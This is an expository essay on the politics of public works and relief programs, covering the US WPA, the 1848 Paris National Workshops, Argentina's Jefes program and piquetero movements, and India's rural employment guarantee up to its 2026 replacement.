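In *Old Patronage during the New Deal*, Ternullo and Shachter (2024) tested whether city machines, party organizations that trade jobs and favors for support, turned work relief jobs into votes. The WPA typically employed about twice as many people in a city as the local government did. They identified which of the 100 largest cities had Democratic machines in the 1930s, then compared changes in the Democratic vote in machine counties and other counties, in states where work relief had grown by similar amounts.

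Cities run by political machines did not get more work relief than other cities with similar needs, and the machines did not win Roosevelt any detectable extra votes. Chicago and Pittsburgh, which historians often cite as examples, voted no more heavily for him after 1936 than synthetic controls built from cities without machines. But Democratic Senate candidates did benefit. In states with average growth in work relief, their share of the vote rose about four percentage points more in machine counties than elsewhere between 1932 and 1936.

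This result qualifies the case for federal control but doesn't contradict it. Federal oversight may have limited what ward bosses could do with the jobs, while Senate confirmation of administrators gave senators a way to use them. There is some doubt about that explanation because FERA and the CWA, whose administrators needed no Senate approval, operated for much of the period. Political machines may also have worked harder for senators for reasons unrelated to relief.

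### The 1938 campaign and the Hatch Act

Complaints about the WPA peaked in 1938. Journalists reported that local Democrats were making WPA workers donate part of their pay, campaign during working hours and put up roadside advertisements for the party. The number of WPA jobs in key states had also risen sharply in September and October of both 1936 and 1938, just before elections. The recession that began in 1937 was a good reason to hire more people in 1938, but it doesn't explain the rise in 1936.

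The best-known scandal was in Kentucky, where Alben Barkley, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was defending his seat against the state's governor, A. B. Chandler. Barkley's supporters pressed WPA workers to back him, while Chandler's pressed state employees to back the governor. Barkley won the primary, and a Senate committee later condemned the misuse of relief there and in other states. In New Mexico, federal prosecutors charged about twenty friends and relatives of Senator Dennis Chavez with misusing WPA funds. Macdonald notes that Chavez was at home helping to defend them when the Senate held a crucial vote on relief spending in January 1939.

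Newspapers also reported that Hopkins had told friends, "we shall tax and tax and spend and spend and elect and elect." Hopkins denied saying it. If he hoped the spending would make him popular, it had limited success. In a Gallup poll that month on a possible 1940 presidential race, he lost to the Republican Thomas Dewey by 61 percent to 39, though he won 60 percent of people on relief.

Congress responded in August 1939 with the Hatch Act, named after Senator Carl Hatch of New Mexico. The act made it a crime to promise or withhold relief jobs in return for political support, or to ask people on relief for campaign contributions. It also barred most federal employees from taking an active part in campaigns. Congress did not place similar limits on its own members. It had accidentally left Senate confirmation of WPA officials out of the 1938 relief act, and restored it in 1939 over fierce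 opposition in the House. One Virginia congressman warned that requiring confirmation would throw the WPA into the middle of local politics in every state.

The scandals don't prove that pressure on workers changed many votes. But taking part of a relief worker's wages is an abuse even if he still votes as he likes, and it gave taxpayers good reason to think the program unfair.

### Bonds, volunteers and medals

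Caprettini and Voth (2022), in *New Deal, New Patriots*, examined whether places that received more New Deal money made greater voluntary sacrifices in the Second World War, as a test of people's attachment to their country rather than to a party. They counted army volunteers, medals for bravery and purchases of war bonds, which tied up savings for ten years at a low return. They adjusted for volunteering and medals in the First World War so that counties with a long military tradition would not distort the results.

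Counties with twice as much New Deal spending per resident bought about 19 percent more war bonds, supplied 8 percent more volunteers and won 16 percent more medals. The result for medals is the least certain, because an average county had only about one medal recipient for every 7,000 people. The relationship was no stronger where Roosevelt was popular, which suggests that people were not simply returning a favor to him.

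The best evidence on created work comes from individual records. Caprettini and Voth matched army files to the 1940 census and compared men of the same age and county who had not finished high school. Those who worked for the WPA were about a third more likely to volunteer for the army. Gratitude is one possible reason, as it is for the CCC men who enlisted more often, and pay is another. A soldier earned $50 a month in 1942, about half what a typical man had earned in 1939, so a WPA worker gave up much less pay by enlisting than a man with a good job.

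Caprettini and Voth have stronger evidence that farm aid increased patriotism. Counties received more of it if they had suffered droughts in the 1930s or if their congressman sat on the House Agriculture Committee. Neither factor predicted patriotism in the First World War, but both predicted more war bond purchases, volunteers and medals in the Second. Farm aid consisted of grants and loans, and some of the grants paid farmers to leave land unplanted. In counties that received more of this aid, farm owners volunteered more, but farm laborers, who could lose work when land went unplanted, volunteered less.

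Across counties, patriotic behavior was most consistently linked to aid to farmers, public assistance and help for homeowners, not to the number of people in emergency jobs. Government help seems to have strengthened people's attachment to the government whether or not they had to work for the money.

### Strikes by relief workers

WPA workers protested despite their gratitude. The Workers Alliance, which socialist and communist organizers helped build from 1935, acted as a union for the unemployed and people on work relief. It took up individual grievances, lobbied for bigger relief budgets and organized marches and sit-ins. Opponents thought it absurd for people on relief to bargain with the taxpayers who supported them, but Alliance members saw the WPA as their employer.

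The largest protest was about pay. Macdonald notes that the CWA had paid prevailing wages for a full working week. The WPA at first paid a fixed monthly "security wage", which unions feared would drag down wages in ordinary jobs. In 1936 the unions won a compromise that kept the monthly sum but paid skilled workers the local hourly rate, so they worked fewer hours. For example, if the monthly wage were $90 and the local rate $1.50 an hour, a bricklayer would work 60 hours a month.

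In June 1939 Congress required nearly everyone on the WPA to work 130 hours a month. A bricklayer would now earn about 69 cents an hour. Building workers walked out in early July, and more than 100,000 people joined the strikes, which the craft unions led with support from the Workers Alliance. In Minneapolis, people died in clashes between strikers and police, and federal prosecutors later won convictions against some strikers.

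Roosevelt said people could not strike against the government, and the WPA dismissed workers who stayed away for more than a few days. Congress kept the 130-hour rule. A new schedule of monthly pay took effect on September 1, according to a WPA progress report (1939).

The unemployed of Marienthal had many grievances but seldom organized. WPA workers shared an employer, saw one another every day and could stop work together, so created work may have made protest easier. However, WPA strikers wanted better terms from the program and showed little interest in bringing down the government, which they still expected to respond to their demands.

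### The end of the WPA

War production and military service ended the mass unemployment that had persisted through the New Deal, and by 1943 the unemployment rate was below 2 percent. In December 1942 Roosevelt ordered the WPA to wind down, and it closed the following June. Most people who could work had other jobs or military service open to them by then, so the closure is not evidence of what would happen if a government ended created work on that scale while jobs were scarce.

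Earlier cuts provide only limited evidence, because many of the workers returned to relief jobs. The 1939 relief act required the WPA to dismiss most people who had worked for it continuously for 18 months, and hundreds of thousands lost their jobs that summer, when unemployment was still high. They could reapply after 30 days, and many returned. Roosevelt had closed the CWA in the spring of 1934, when more than a fifth of the labor force was out of work. Some of its workers protested, but FERA took many of them onto its own projects at lower pay.

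## Work created to end unrest: Paris in 1848 and Argentina after 2001

Roosevelt closed the WPA once the war had brought jobs back, but Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, two American scholars of welfare, thought governments usually expand and cut relief in response to unrest. Their book *Regulating the Poor* (1971) argues that relief grows when mass unemployment leads to disorder, and afterwards shrinks to a minimum that pushes people back into work, according to a summary in the online magazine Phenomenal World (2020). On this theory, governments create work because they fear disorder among the unemployed.

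The New Deal can't show whether unrest or need led the government to expand relief, because the two rose together and had both subsided by 1943. Researchers therefore looked at American cash welfare in the 1960s, when the rolls grew quickly in a booming economy while riots spread through Black neighborhoods. Albritton (1979), in *Social Amelioration through Mass Insurgency?*, reexamined the data Piven and Cloward had used and found no support for a link between disorder and growing caseloads.

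According to *The Political Response to Black Insurgency* (Fording 2001), most later studies did find that democracies often respond to unrest by expanding welfare, but they didn't explain why. Politicians might be responding to a neglected group that had finally made itself heard, or they might simply want to regain control, in which case they should be as ready to imprison people as to pay them. Fording compared welfare rolls, imprisonment and Black political violence across US states in the 1960s and 1970s, and concluded that the desire for control explained the pattern better.

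Even if fear of unrest makes governments spend, the spending may not reduce the unrest. Paris in 1848 and Argentina after 2001 are useful tests because in both cases the government created work on a huge scale while people were protesting in the streets.

### The National Workshops

In February 1848 a revolution in Paris overthrew the king. The new republican government promised a right to work, and within days it set up National Workshops for the unemployed. The socialist Louis Blanc had proposed workshops run by the workers themselves, but the government's were quite different. According to an editor's note to Marx's *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte*, ministers wanted to discredit Blanc's ideas, and organized the men on military lines for use against the radicals.

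Enrollment in the workshops grew from a few thousand in early March to more than 100,000 by June, in a city of about a million people. Most of the work was moving earth, and there was never enough of it. Men earned two francs a day when they worked and one and a half when there was no work, according to Ohio University's *June Days (June 22-26, 1848)*. Women got 12 sous, or 0.6 francs. Skilled craftsmen found no work in their trades. The encyclopedia article *June Days* describes the workshops as little more than a system for registering people for a meager dole.

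The government had meanwhile raised direct taxes by 45 percent. Landowners and peasants turned against the workshops, and many refused to pay the tax, according to the article *June Days uprising* on Kris Yotam's wiki. In April the country elected a mainly moderate and conservative Assembly. The people paying for the workshops lived far from Paris and got no visible benefit, which gave the workshops a legitimacy problem that the WPA largely avoided.

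On June 21 the government ordered young men in the workshops to join the army and sent workers from the provinces home. Barricades went up, and the army and its auxiliaries retook the city after four days of fighting in which thousands of people were killed or wounded. The government formally disbanded the workshops on July 3.

### Would Paris have risen anyway?

In May, while the workshops were still paying wages, a crowd invaded the Assembly, and the authorities quickly cleared it. Officials also believed that radicals were secretly making weapons for an uprising at a popular banquet in July. Ministers didn't want to ban the banquet, because banning one had set off the February revolution. Age of Revolutions' *Choosing June* (2021) cites an account by the writer Maxime Du Camp. According to Du Camp, the finance minister, Michel Goudchaux, told him that the government had rushed to close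 the workshops so that it could fight before the other side was ready.

If the story is true, some ministers expected the closure to cause a revolt and went ahead partly for that reason. But the story is second-hand, and a minister whose government had just fought its own citizens had a strong motive to claim that those citizens had been about to attack.

The closure probably determined when the revolt came and how many people joined it. It took away the income of men who had no other work and required many of them to leave the city. The anger predated the closure and came from disappointed hopes for the republic as well as from unemployment. Without the closure, there might still have been an uprising in July, but the radicals would have had to recruit men who risked losing two francs a day by joining.

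Some of the men who put down the revolt were also on the public payroll. The government had recruited a new force, the Mobile Guard, largely from young unemployed Parisians, and most of them fought for the government, so poverty alone doesn't explain who rebelled. The guardsmen still had their jobs, and they had officers and comrades to be loyal to. The workshops had also organized unemployed men into squads and brigades, but by June those men had little reason to be loyal to the government that had organized them.

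### Argentina's program for heads of household

In December 2001, after three years of recession, Argentina's government limited how much people could withdraw from their bank accounts. Savers and the unemployed protested together. Kostzer (2008) recounts in *Argentina* that police killed more than thirty people and the president left office by helicopter. The share of people below the poverty line rose from 37 percent in October 2001 to 58 percent a year later.

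Eduardo Duhalde, whom Congress appointed president in January 2002, responded with Plan Jefes y Jefas de Hogar Desocupados, a program for unemployed heads of household. Kostzer, an economist who worked with the labor ministry, writes that the government introduced it under public pressure. Ministry staff had already noticed that protesters wanted something that looked like a job, "not just charity." So far this is what Piven and Cloward would predict.

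Jefes paid 150 pesos a month, three quarters of the minimum wage, to unemployed heads of household with children or disabled dependents. In return, they had to do at least 20 hours a week of community work, training or schooling. By late 2002 the program covered about two million households. At its peak it employed about 13 percent of the labor force and, with a smaller sister program, cost 1 percent of GDP, according to *Public Employment and Women* (Tcherneva and Wray, 2007).

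Tcherneva and Wray call Jefes a limited job guarantee. The government advertised the program as universal, then admitted few people who had not signed up by May 17, 2002. Officials added the work requirement as something of an afterthought, partly because of reports that towns were enrolling their own employees and that local civil servants were signing up their wives. The founding decree never made clear whether the 150 pesos was a wage or a benefit, and people on both the left and the right complained about that.

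### Who joined and what they gained

Galasso and Ravallion (2004), in *Social Protection in a Crisis*, compared participants with similar people who had applied but had not yet received anything. The two groups looked much alike before the crisis, but those who joined first may have been more desperate or better connected, so the comparison is weaker than one based on a lottery.

About 69 percent of participants were women, and most were not heads of household. A third failed even a loose version of the eligibility rules. About 80 percent of the working-age people who met the rules and were working or looking for work were not in the program. Still, participants were poor. Without the payments, their household income per person would have been about 17 percent of the average for economically active adults.

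The government's statistics office calculated that Jefes had cut the unemployment rate by 5.8 percentage points, assuming that everyone in the program would otherwise have been unemployed. Galasso and Ravallion estimate that without it, 37 percent of participants would have had other work, 30 percent would have been unemployed and 33 percent would have been outside the labor force, which implies that Jefes lowered the unemployment rate by only 2.5 points. Participants gave up about 50 pesos of other earnings on average, so their net gain was about 100 pesos. This reduced extreme poverty by around two percentage points but barely changed the ordinary poverty rate.

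In October 2002 about 64 percent of participants were doing the required hours. They baked bread, ran soup kitchens, sewed school uniforms and repaired old books for libraries in poor areas. In a ministry survey that Tcherneva and Wray report, 90 percent said they were satisfied with the program. They attributed this much more often to being able to do something or help the community than to the income. Over 70 percent said they had felt respected when they applied, rather than undervalued or politically used.

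Tcherneva and Wray also asked nearly a hundred participants in and around Buenos Aires whether they would rather get the same money and stay at home. All of them said no, and many explained that they would feel useless at home or that they liked meeting their neighbors.

Such unanimity is a reason for caution. Tcherneva and Wray support job guarantees, and they say their sample was not representative. Supervisors had assembled some of the groups, and one of the two interpreters was Kostzer, then an economist at the ministry that ran the program. Few people would tell such visitors that they would rather be paid to do nothing. The Rohingya workers who turned down cash to work a week without pay gave better evidence, because they gave up money rather than only stating a preference.

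The Argentine government later offered poor mothers an alternative, a cash benefit called Familias that required no work. By 2007 women were moving to it in large numbers. This suggests that some would give up a created job for enough money. It doesn't prove that they disliked working, because officials were pushing them to switch and Familias paid more to women with more children.

Satisfaction also depended on what people had done before. Kostzer reports that those who had never worked outside the home, or had only had bad jobs, were happy with their tasks. Middle-aged people who had lost regular jobs saw the program as a stopgap and worried that the longer they stayed, the harder it would be to return to regular work. Tcherneva and Wray met one man who had spent 40 years at a printing press before losing his job to automation, five years short of retirement. He was growing vegetables to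 feed himself and had no idea what he would do when he became too frail to work the land.

Employers had the opposite complaint. Farmers who paid less than the minimum wage for a few weeks of harvesting couldn't find workers, because anyone who left Jefes might not get back in. The ministry eventually let people leave for short periods and return.

### How the piqueteros got hold of places

Since 1997, unemployed Argentines had been blocking roads to demand jobs and aid, which earned them the name *piqueteros*, or picketers. Their success surprised scholars. According to Torre's *In the Shadow of the Neoliberal Reforms*, researchers had long thought that losing work made people too apathetic and resigned to organize, much as Jahoda and colleagues had found in Marienthal.

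Created work seems to have been part of the reason Argentina's unemployed organized. An earlier program called Trabajar, which began in the mid-1990s, covered only about 8 percent of the unemployed and had no clear rules for choosing participants or renewing their places. Garay (2007), in *Social policy and collective action*, argues that this gave unemployed people a shared grievance and something specific to demand. Trabajar also let community associations propose projects and administer the places on them. The associations learned to put up roadblocks because the government would negotiate only after they did. WPA workers also organized around their relief jobs, but they struck over pay, while the piqueteros fought for control of the jobs.

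Under Jefes, the ministry paid participants directly, but somebody had to organize the work. An association could open a soup kitchen, get it approved as a project, send the ministry a list of the people working there, and then supervise them. This gave the association members who came every day, a service the neighborhood relied on, and some influence over who kept a place in the program.

The piqueteros were more prominent than their share of the program suggested. In a survey that Galasso and Ravallion cite, about 7 percent of participants had registered through piquetero groups or neighborhood associations, and about 10 percent through *punteros*, the local brokers of political parties. Some brokers reportedly took around 50 pesos a month, a third of the payment. Most participants got their places through town halls. The program's designers had wanted people to register at their children's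 schools, where teachers knew the families, but the government gave the job to the municipalities, partly so that local governments would get some political credit.

Opinions differ on whether the movements were any better than the brokers. The article *Los movimientos de desocupados y la promesa de igualdad social* argues that they limited the reach of the parties' clientelist networks, and *Neoliberal Workfare and the Battle for Grassroots Control in Argentina* describes one group that ran its places on its own principles while keeping its political independence. Competition between movements and brokers gives poor people more than one place to seek help. But a participant still needed the goodwill of whoever kept the list, even though the government had called the benefit an entitlement.

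### Buying peace or rewarding protest

Jefes did not immediately end the unrest. In June 2002, weeks after the program began on a large scale, police killed two piqueteros near the Pueyrredón Bridge, on the edge of Buenos Aires. Protests also did not fade as the economy recovered. The table shows the yearly number of protests, taken from *From Top To Bottom (and Back To The Top Again)* (Moscovich 2012), alongside the unemployment rate.

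| Year | Protests | Unemployment rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 294 | 18.3% (October) |
| 2002 | 319 | 21.5% (second quarter) |
| 2005 | 702 | 12.1% (second quarter) |
| 2006 | 464 | 10.4% (second quarter) |

Moscovich studied Argentina's provinces from 2002 to 2006 and found that federal spending made protests more frequent, particularly when it bypassed the provincial governments. Moscovich argues that presidents used social organizations as allies against powerful governors and answered protests with more funds, so protesting became a normal way to seek federal money.

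The way the government distributed the earlier program supports this. Lodola found that provinces with more piquetero protest got a larger share of Trabajar, though not in every year. *Distributive Politics of Emergency Employment Programs in Argentina (1993-2002)* (2007) also found that mobilization affected distribution, but so did the parties of the president and the governor.

But the number of protests is a poor measure of peace. Unlike the protests of December 2001, the 702 protests of 2005 did not bring down a president. In a growing economy, many people protest because they see a chance of getting more, and they are much less dangerous to a government than people who have lost their savings. Moscovich's spending figures also cover much more than Jefes, which had closed to new entrants and was shrinking while protest grew. The shrinking of Jefes during that period also fits poorly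 with Piven and Cloward's argument, since they would expect a government to cut relief after protest had died down.

Del Tredici, González and Zarazaga (2023) argue in *Comprando paz social* that the money did buy peace. They reviewed 364 national programs from 2008 to 2019 and picked out 27 that gave direct aid to poor people. They called a program discretionary if it reached only some of those who qualified, used intermediaries, or relied on someone's judgment of whether participants had met the conditions. Created work usually counted as discretionary, while a child allowance paid automatically to every qualifying family did not.

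Mauricio Macri, a center-right president elected in 2015, had campaigned against discretionary aid. In office, he increased its share of the spending and channeled it through movements that mostly sided with the opposition, so he is unlikely to have expected their members' votes. Del Tredici and colleagues conclude that Macri and his predecessor, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, were both paying to prevent an outbreak of unrest. In *Buying stones*, they use a database of protests from the same years to argue that discretionary spending reduced conflict, and find that automatic benefits had a different effect.

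The two sets of findings cover different years, and they can both be right. Suppose a group blocks a bridge and goes home once the ministry gives it 500 places. Another group, which has no places, learns that it can get them by blocking a road. Each deal can bring quiet for a while even as the policy as a whole makes roadblocks more common.

When a government can choose who gets a place on a works program, it can offer places to end a protest, which gives people a reason to protest. If the law gives a job to everyone who qualifies, as India promised its rural households before it repealed its guarantee, blocking a road can't get anybody a larger share of the places. But the government then has no places to offer the protesters in return for leaving. Such deals bring only a truce in any case, because a leader who calls off a march in return for 500 places has not accepted the political order.

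### The end of the Argentine programs

Later governments replaced Jefes with other programs, including one that employed people in cooperatives on local public works. The piqueteros' methods survived. In 2011 activists founded a confederation for informal workers and people in workfare programs. It later became part of a larger union, the UTEP. *Rethinking Working-class Politics*, by Bascuas, Felder and colleagues, traces the confederation in part to the changing role of social assistance.

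Javier Milei, who became president in December 2023, set out to remove the movements from the system. Earlier governments had granted benefits to end roadblocks, but his government warned that people who blocked roads would lose theirs. In 2024 it split the main work program, Potenciar Trabajo, in two. It moved people it considered employable into Volver al Trabajo ("Back to Work"), which emphasized training, and others into a support program called Acompañamiento Social.

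In July 2026 an appeals court lifted an injunction that had kept Volver al Trabajo going. *La Justicia le habilitó al Gobierno dejar de pagar el plan social* (Fuego Simondet, 2026) reports that the ruling let the government stop paying 78,000 pesos a month to about 900,000 people. Payments were to stop from August, according to La Noticia 1 (2026). The replacement was a training program that paid no cash and did not automatically enroll existing recipients, according to Perfil's *La motosierra de Javier Milei puso fin al último plan social* (2026).

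On July 22 the UTEP and another group, Polo Obrero, tried to block the roads into Buenos Aires. La Nación's *Violento enfrentamiento entre piqueteros y las fuerzas de seguridad* (2026) describes clashes between protesters and security forces at the Pueyrredón Bridge and incidents in the city of Rosario. The government went ahead anyway. Its draft budget for 2027 provides for 200,000 people in Acompañamiento Social, according to Muñoz Pederzoli's *Planes sociales* (2026).

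Milei's government cut off several times as many people as the French government did in 1848, but it faced clashes rather than an insurrection. One likely reason is that the people it cut off had less to lose. The monthly payment had stayed at 78,000 pesos since December 2023 while prices more than doubled, so few people can have been living on it by the end. They were also scattered across a large country, whereas the men of the National Workshops were together in the capital and already organized into brigades. And Milei had spent two and a half years weakening the organizations before he stopped the payments. A government that wants to end created work without a revolt might learn from this to let inflation reduce the value of the pay first, which would hurt anyone who relies on such a program for a living.

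## India's rural employment guarantee, 2006–2026

In 2005 India's Parliament unanimously gave rural households a legal right to paid work. Under the Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Act (MGNREGA), villagers only had to apply, whereas Argentine associations blocked roads to get places on a works program.

A household could claim up to 100 days of unskilled manual work each financial year at the minimum wage. If officials did not provide work within 15 days, the applicant was entitled to an unemployment allowance. The law also required social audits, in which villagers check the official records of work and wages against what happened. Most projects were small and agricultural. In 2008–09 almost half conserved water, and most of the others irrigated or improved farmland or built village roads.

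*Guns and Butter?* (Khanna and Zimmermann, 2015) reports that the guarantee was open to about 70 percent of the population and cost around 1 percent of GDP a year. The program could grow quickly in a crisis because spending followed demand. During the pandemic, the work provided rose from 2.65 billion person-days (a person-day is one day's work by one person) to 3.69 billion, according to *Guarantee expires*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth.

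### How much work people got

The program promised each household 100 days of work a year, but households in it averaged only 38 to 52 days a year from 2008–09 onward, according to government figures in The Pioneer's *Average MGNREGS workdays fell to 43 in FY26, lowest in decade* (2026). Research that Khanna and Zimmermann cite found that many people who wanted work couldn't get it, especially in poorer states, though some households may not have wanted the full 100 days. Officials also underpaid workers and claimed wages for people who didn't exist.

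Workers were also often paid late. In a 2023 study of 11 states, cited by the Indian news site The Wire, 70 percent of wage payments arrived after the 15-day legal limit. By February 2025 the central government owed about 234 billion rupees for wages and materials, more than a quarter of the program's annual budget. The economist Jean Drèze, who helped shape the law, told The Wire that late and unreliable pay had severely discouraged workers. If people stop applying because they expect to be paid late, official records will show less demand for work, and the program may seem to be meeting it.

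The government had tried to reduce fraud by linking payments to biometric identity numbers and requiring photographs of workers at the start and end of each day. Critics say these systems excluded legitimate workers. LibTech India, a group that monitors rural public services, found that officials had removed 80 million people from the program's registry in two financial years. The central government told Parliament that the states were responsible for deletions.

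### Comparing districts on either side of a cutoff

Indian officials hoped that the guarantee would weaken the Maoist insurgency, which has fought the state since 1967, mainly in poor areas of eastern India. The guarantee started in 200 districts in February 2006, reached another 130 in April 2007 and covered the rest of rural India from April 2008. The poorest districts generally came first, and they also had the most violence, so a simple comparison between early and late districts could be misleading.

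Khanna and Zimmermann used a regression discontinuity, a method that here compares districts just on either side of a cutoff. The government gave each state a number of early places in the program based on its share of India's poor, then ranked the districts within the state by wages, farm productivity and caste composition. If a state had ten places, its tenth-poorest district got the program and its eleventh-poorest had to wait. Those two districts should have been similar, so a difference in violence between them probably came from the program. The rankings used data from the early 1990s, which local politicians could no longer alter.

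The government did not follow its own formula exactly. The formula correctly predicted whether a district started in the first phase for 83 percent of districts, and crossing the cutoff changed the probability of getting the program by only about 40 percentage points. The researchers therefore used the formula's prediction as an instrumental variable, as Johnson and colleagues used wet weather, and divided the difference in violence at the cutoff by the change in probability. For example, if districts just inside the cutoff had 0.24 more deaths a month than those just outside, the estimated effect would be 0.24 ÷ 0.40, or 0.6 more deaths a month.

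Too few districts were near the cutoff for a precise estimate, so Khanna and Zimmermann also used districts further away and adjusted for their rank. They got similar results when they narrowed the range around the cutoff.

### More violence, then less

Khanna and Zimmermann found that the program increased deaths by 0.55 to 0.75 a month per district during its first 14 months. The average in Maoist-affected districts over the whole study period was 0.44 deaths a month. Most of the additional dead were Maoists, and the police started many of the additional attacks. Maoists also attacked civilians more often, but police deaths did not clearly rise.

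The researchers think civilians began giving the police more information about Maoist insurgents because the program made the government seem more committed to helping the poor. The police could then find and attack the insurgents, who retaliated against suspected informers. Violence rose almost immediately, before most people could have received much work, so people may have been responding to the promise of jobs. A rise in police activity for some other reason could explain part of the pattern, but other crimes showed no clear change. The researchers had no direct data on how much information civilians gave.

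The size of the increase is also doubtful. Khanna and Zimmermann calculate that the program led to about 914 additional deaths in a year, but their data contain only 2,030 deaths over more than three years, or about 625 a year. An effect measured near the cutoff may not apply to every district. A simpler study, *Fighting Maoist violence with promises* (Khanna and Zimmermann, 2014), compared changes in early districts with changes elsewhere and estimated about 410 additional deaths. It also found that the police captured more Maoists after the program began.

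*Can workfare programs moderate conflict?* (Fetzer, 2020) reached a much more hopeful conclusion using data up to 2014. Before the guarantee, poor monsoons reduced farm output and wages, and violence tended to increase. After the guarantee began, the link between rainfall and violence disappeared. Fetzer's *Non-Technical Summary* reports that participation fell by about 0.46 percent for every 1 percent increase in monsoon rain, so people used the program most when farming went badly. Harvest wages also stopped falling after poor rains, which protected laborers who never joined the program.

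This is the pattern to expect if created work acts as insurance. Cash might provide the same insurance, but officials would have to work out quickly who had lost income. With a guarantee of manual work, those people identify themselves by applying.

The two findings can both be right, because they cover different periods. The Century Foundation's *Reducing Climate Shocks in India Through Social Insurance* reports that Fetzer found conflict fell by 30 to 50 percent, but not until two years after the program began. Khanna and Zimmermann's data end in March 2008, and their method could not follow the early districts much longer, because the comparison districts soon got the program too. If better information helped the police defeat the insurgents, violence would rise at first and fall later.

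*(When) Do Anti-Poverty Programs Reduce Violence?* (Dasgupta, Gawande and Kapur, 2014) used local-language press reports and found a large long-run fall in Maoist violence. Khanna and Zimmermann describe an earlier version of the paper, which found that violence rose in the first year and fell in the next.

The mechanism behind the later calm is less clear. Fetzer argues that men with a reliable income had less reason to join the insurgents, much as the Liberian fighters had less reason to become mercenaries when they expected a payment. But research by Vanden Eynde suggests that Maoists attacked more civilians after poor rains to stop hungry people from selling information to the police. If the guarantee made civilians willing to help the police in both good and bad years, that could also have broken the link between rainfall and violence. Fetzer's explanation requires only that men had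 an income, whereas greater willingness to help the police would be some evidence of political consent, unless people were informing mainly for money.

Under either explanation, the government had to deliver the work. Dasgupta and colleagues found that the long-run reduction in violence was overwhelmingly concentrated in districts where the local administration could already run the program. A weak government that promises jobs may therefore see the initial fighting but not the later reduction.

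### Votes depended on delivery

The Congress party, which led the government that created the guarantee, won re-election in 2009, and many people gave the program some of the credit. Zimmermann (2021) tested this by using the cutoffs to compare districts that got the program earlier with those that got it later. Longer exposure reduced support for the government. Zimmermann thinks this is most likely because voters had more time to see how badly officials were running the program.

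An earlier version of Zimmermann's paper supports that explanation. Support fell with longer exposure where implementation was poor, but much less where it was good. In the better-run areas, turnout was higher and incumbents of any party did better. Every rural district had the guarantee by 2009, so these comparisons can't show whether Congress would have done worse without it, but they suggest that voters judged performance and didn't simply reward the party that had promised them work.

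Local politicians in some places could still use public money for clientelism. *The Workforce of Clientelism* (Shenoy and Zimmermann, 2021) matched 300 million welfare payments in West Bengal to village election results and found that local politicians favored loyal supporters and delivered votes to their national parties. *Post-clientelistic initiatives in a patronage democracy* (Das and Maiorano) found no evidence of vote buying by the ruling party in Andhra Pradesh, one of the states that ran the employment guarantee well. The law's political effects could therefore be quite different depending on who administered it.

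### Higher wages on private farms

A job guarantee can help people who don't use it if employers have to compete with it. Early evidence for this in India was mixed. Several studies that Khanna and Zimmermann cite found that private wages rose in the agricultural off-season or where implementation was good, but one that used the cutoffs found no overall increase.

A large experiment in Andhra Pradesh provides better evidence. The state was introducing biometric smartcards to pay workers faster and reduce theft, and researchers randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts, with about 19 million people, received them. *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2023) found that the better-run program raised the earnings of participating households by 14 percent and reduced poverty by 26 percent. About 86 percent of the extra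 income came from outside the program, mainly because private wages and employment both rose.

The rise in private employment is surprising, since employers usually hire fewer people when wages go up. In the American cities that Neumann and colleagues studied, private employment fell after WPA spending increased. But a landowner who employs most of a village's laborers can keep wages low by hiring fewer of them. If the laborers can go to a public worksite, the landowner has to pay more to hire anyone and gains less by limiting hiring. Employment rose most in villages where a few people owned much of the land, which fits this explanation. Workers also spent their higher earnings locally, which may have helped other businesses grow.

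The trial tested an improvement to an existing guarantee, so introducing a new guarantee might have different effects. But it shows that crowding out is not inevitable. It also complicates the critics' complaint about biometric systems, because technology that excluded workers in some places helped workers get paid in Andhra Pradesh.

Landowners earned less from their land after the reform, which helps explain why farmers might object to a guarantee that costs them little in tax.

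### Would workers have preferred cash?

Indian evidence on what the work meant to people is much thinner than the evidence on wages and violence. Down To Earth describes an assessment, commissioned by the National Institute of Rural Development, in which 69 percent of households said the program had helped them avoid hunger and 35 percent said it had spared them demeaning or hazardous work. The second answer suggests that some people valued the quality of the public jobs, but they were comparing those jobs with worse ones, not with cash transfers.

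Workers seem to come mainly for the money. Participation falls when the rains are good, seemingly because many workers leave as soon as farming pays better. The same amount given without a work requirement would also leave them free to earn something else that day. The economists Alik-Lagrange and Ravallion, who studied the guarantee in Bihar, point out that evaluations based only on income ignore how unpleasant the work can be. Digging ponds in the heat is much harder than the light survey job for which many Rohingya workers were willing to give up cash.

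None of this shows that the villagers would choose cash. Some may value having a job outside the home, and women did 62 percent of the work in the new program's first months.

### Parliament replaces the law

In December 2025 Parliament replaced MGNREGA with the Viksit Bharat–Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin) Act, known as VB-G RAM G. Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government introduced the bill with little notice, and the upper house approved it after midnight a few days later, amid opposition protests. By contrast, a parliamentary committee had examined MGNREGA before Parliament passed it in 2005. The new law took effect on July 1, 2026.

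| | MGNREGA | VB-G RAM G |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Days of work a household can claim each year | 100 | 125 |
| Split of costs between the central government and most states | About 90:10 | 60:40 |
| How the central government sets its spending | In principle, by demand for work | By a fixed allocation to each state |
| Who pays if demand exceeds the budget | Mainly the central government | The state |
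| Pause during busy farming seasons | None | Up to 60 days a year |

The government argues that the countryside has changed since 2005 and needs a program that builds more useful things. PIB's *Viksit Bharat* (2026), a briefing from the government's press office, lists four priorities: water, basic infrastructure, assets that help people earn a living, and protection from extreme weather. The government also promises weekly pay, shade and drinking water at worksites, and better-funded administration. The central government budgeted 957 billion rupees for the financial year, which it calls the largest initial allocation ever for a rural employment program. Village councils are to choose the projects. If the plans work, they could weaken the criticism that the program is make-work.

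However, the penalties for failing to provide work or pay on time are small. An applicant who gets no work is entitled to a quarter of the daily wage for the first 30 days and half after that. Compensation for late pay is 0.05 percent of the unpaid amount per day. A worker owed 3,000 rupees for ten days' work would get an extra 45 rupees after a further month's delay, which is unlikely to make a finance ministry release the money sooner.

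Critics think the limit on central spending matters more than the larger number of days. Drèze argues that the law now guarantees only as much work as the central government chooses to fund. Under the new rules, if demand surged as it did in the pandemic, a state would have to pay for the excess itself. Sangeetha G (2026), in *VB G RAM G*, reports that the states' total costs are set to rise fourfold, and in a few states by 5 to 24 times. Chakradhar Buddha of LibTech India expects poorer states, where the need is greatest, to discourage people from asking for work.

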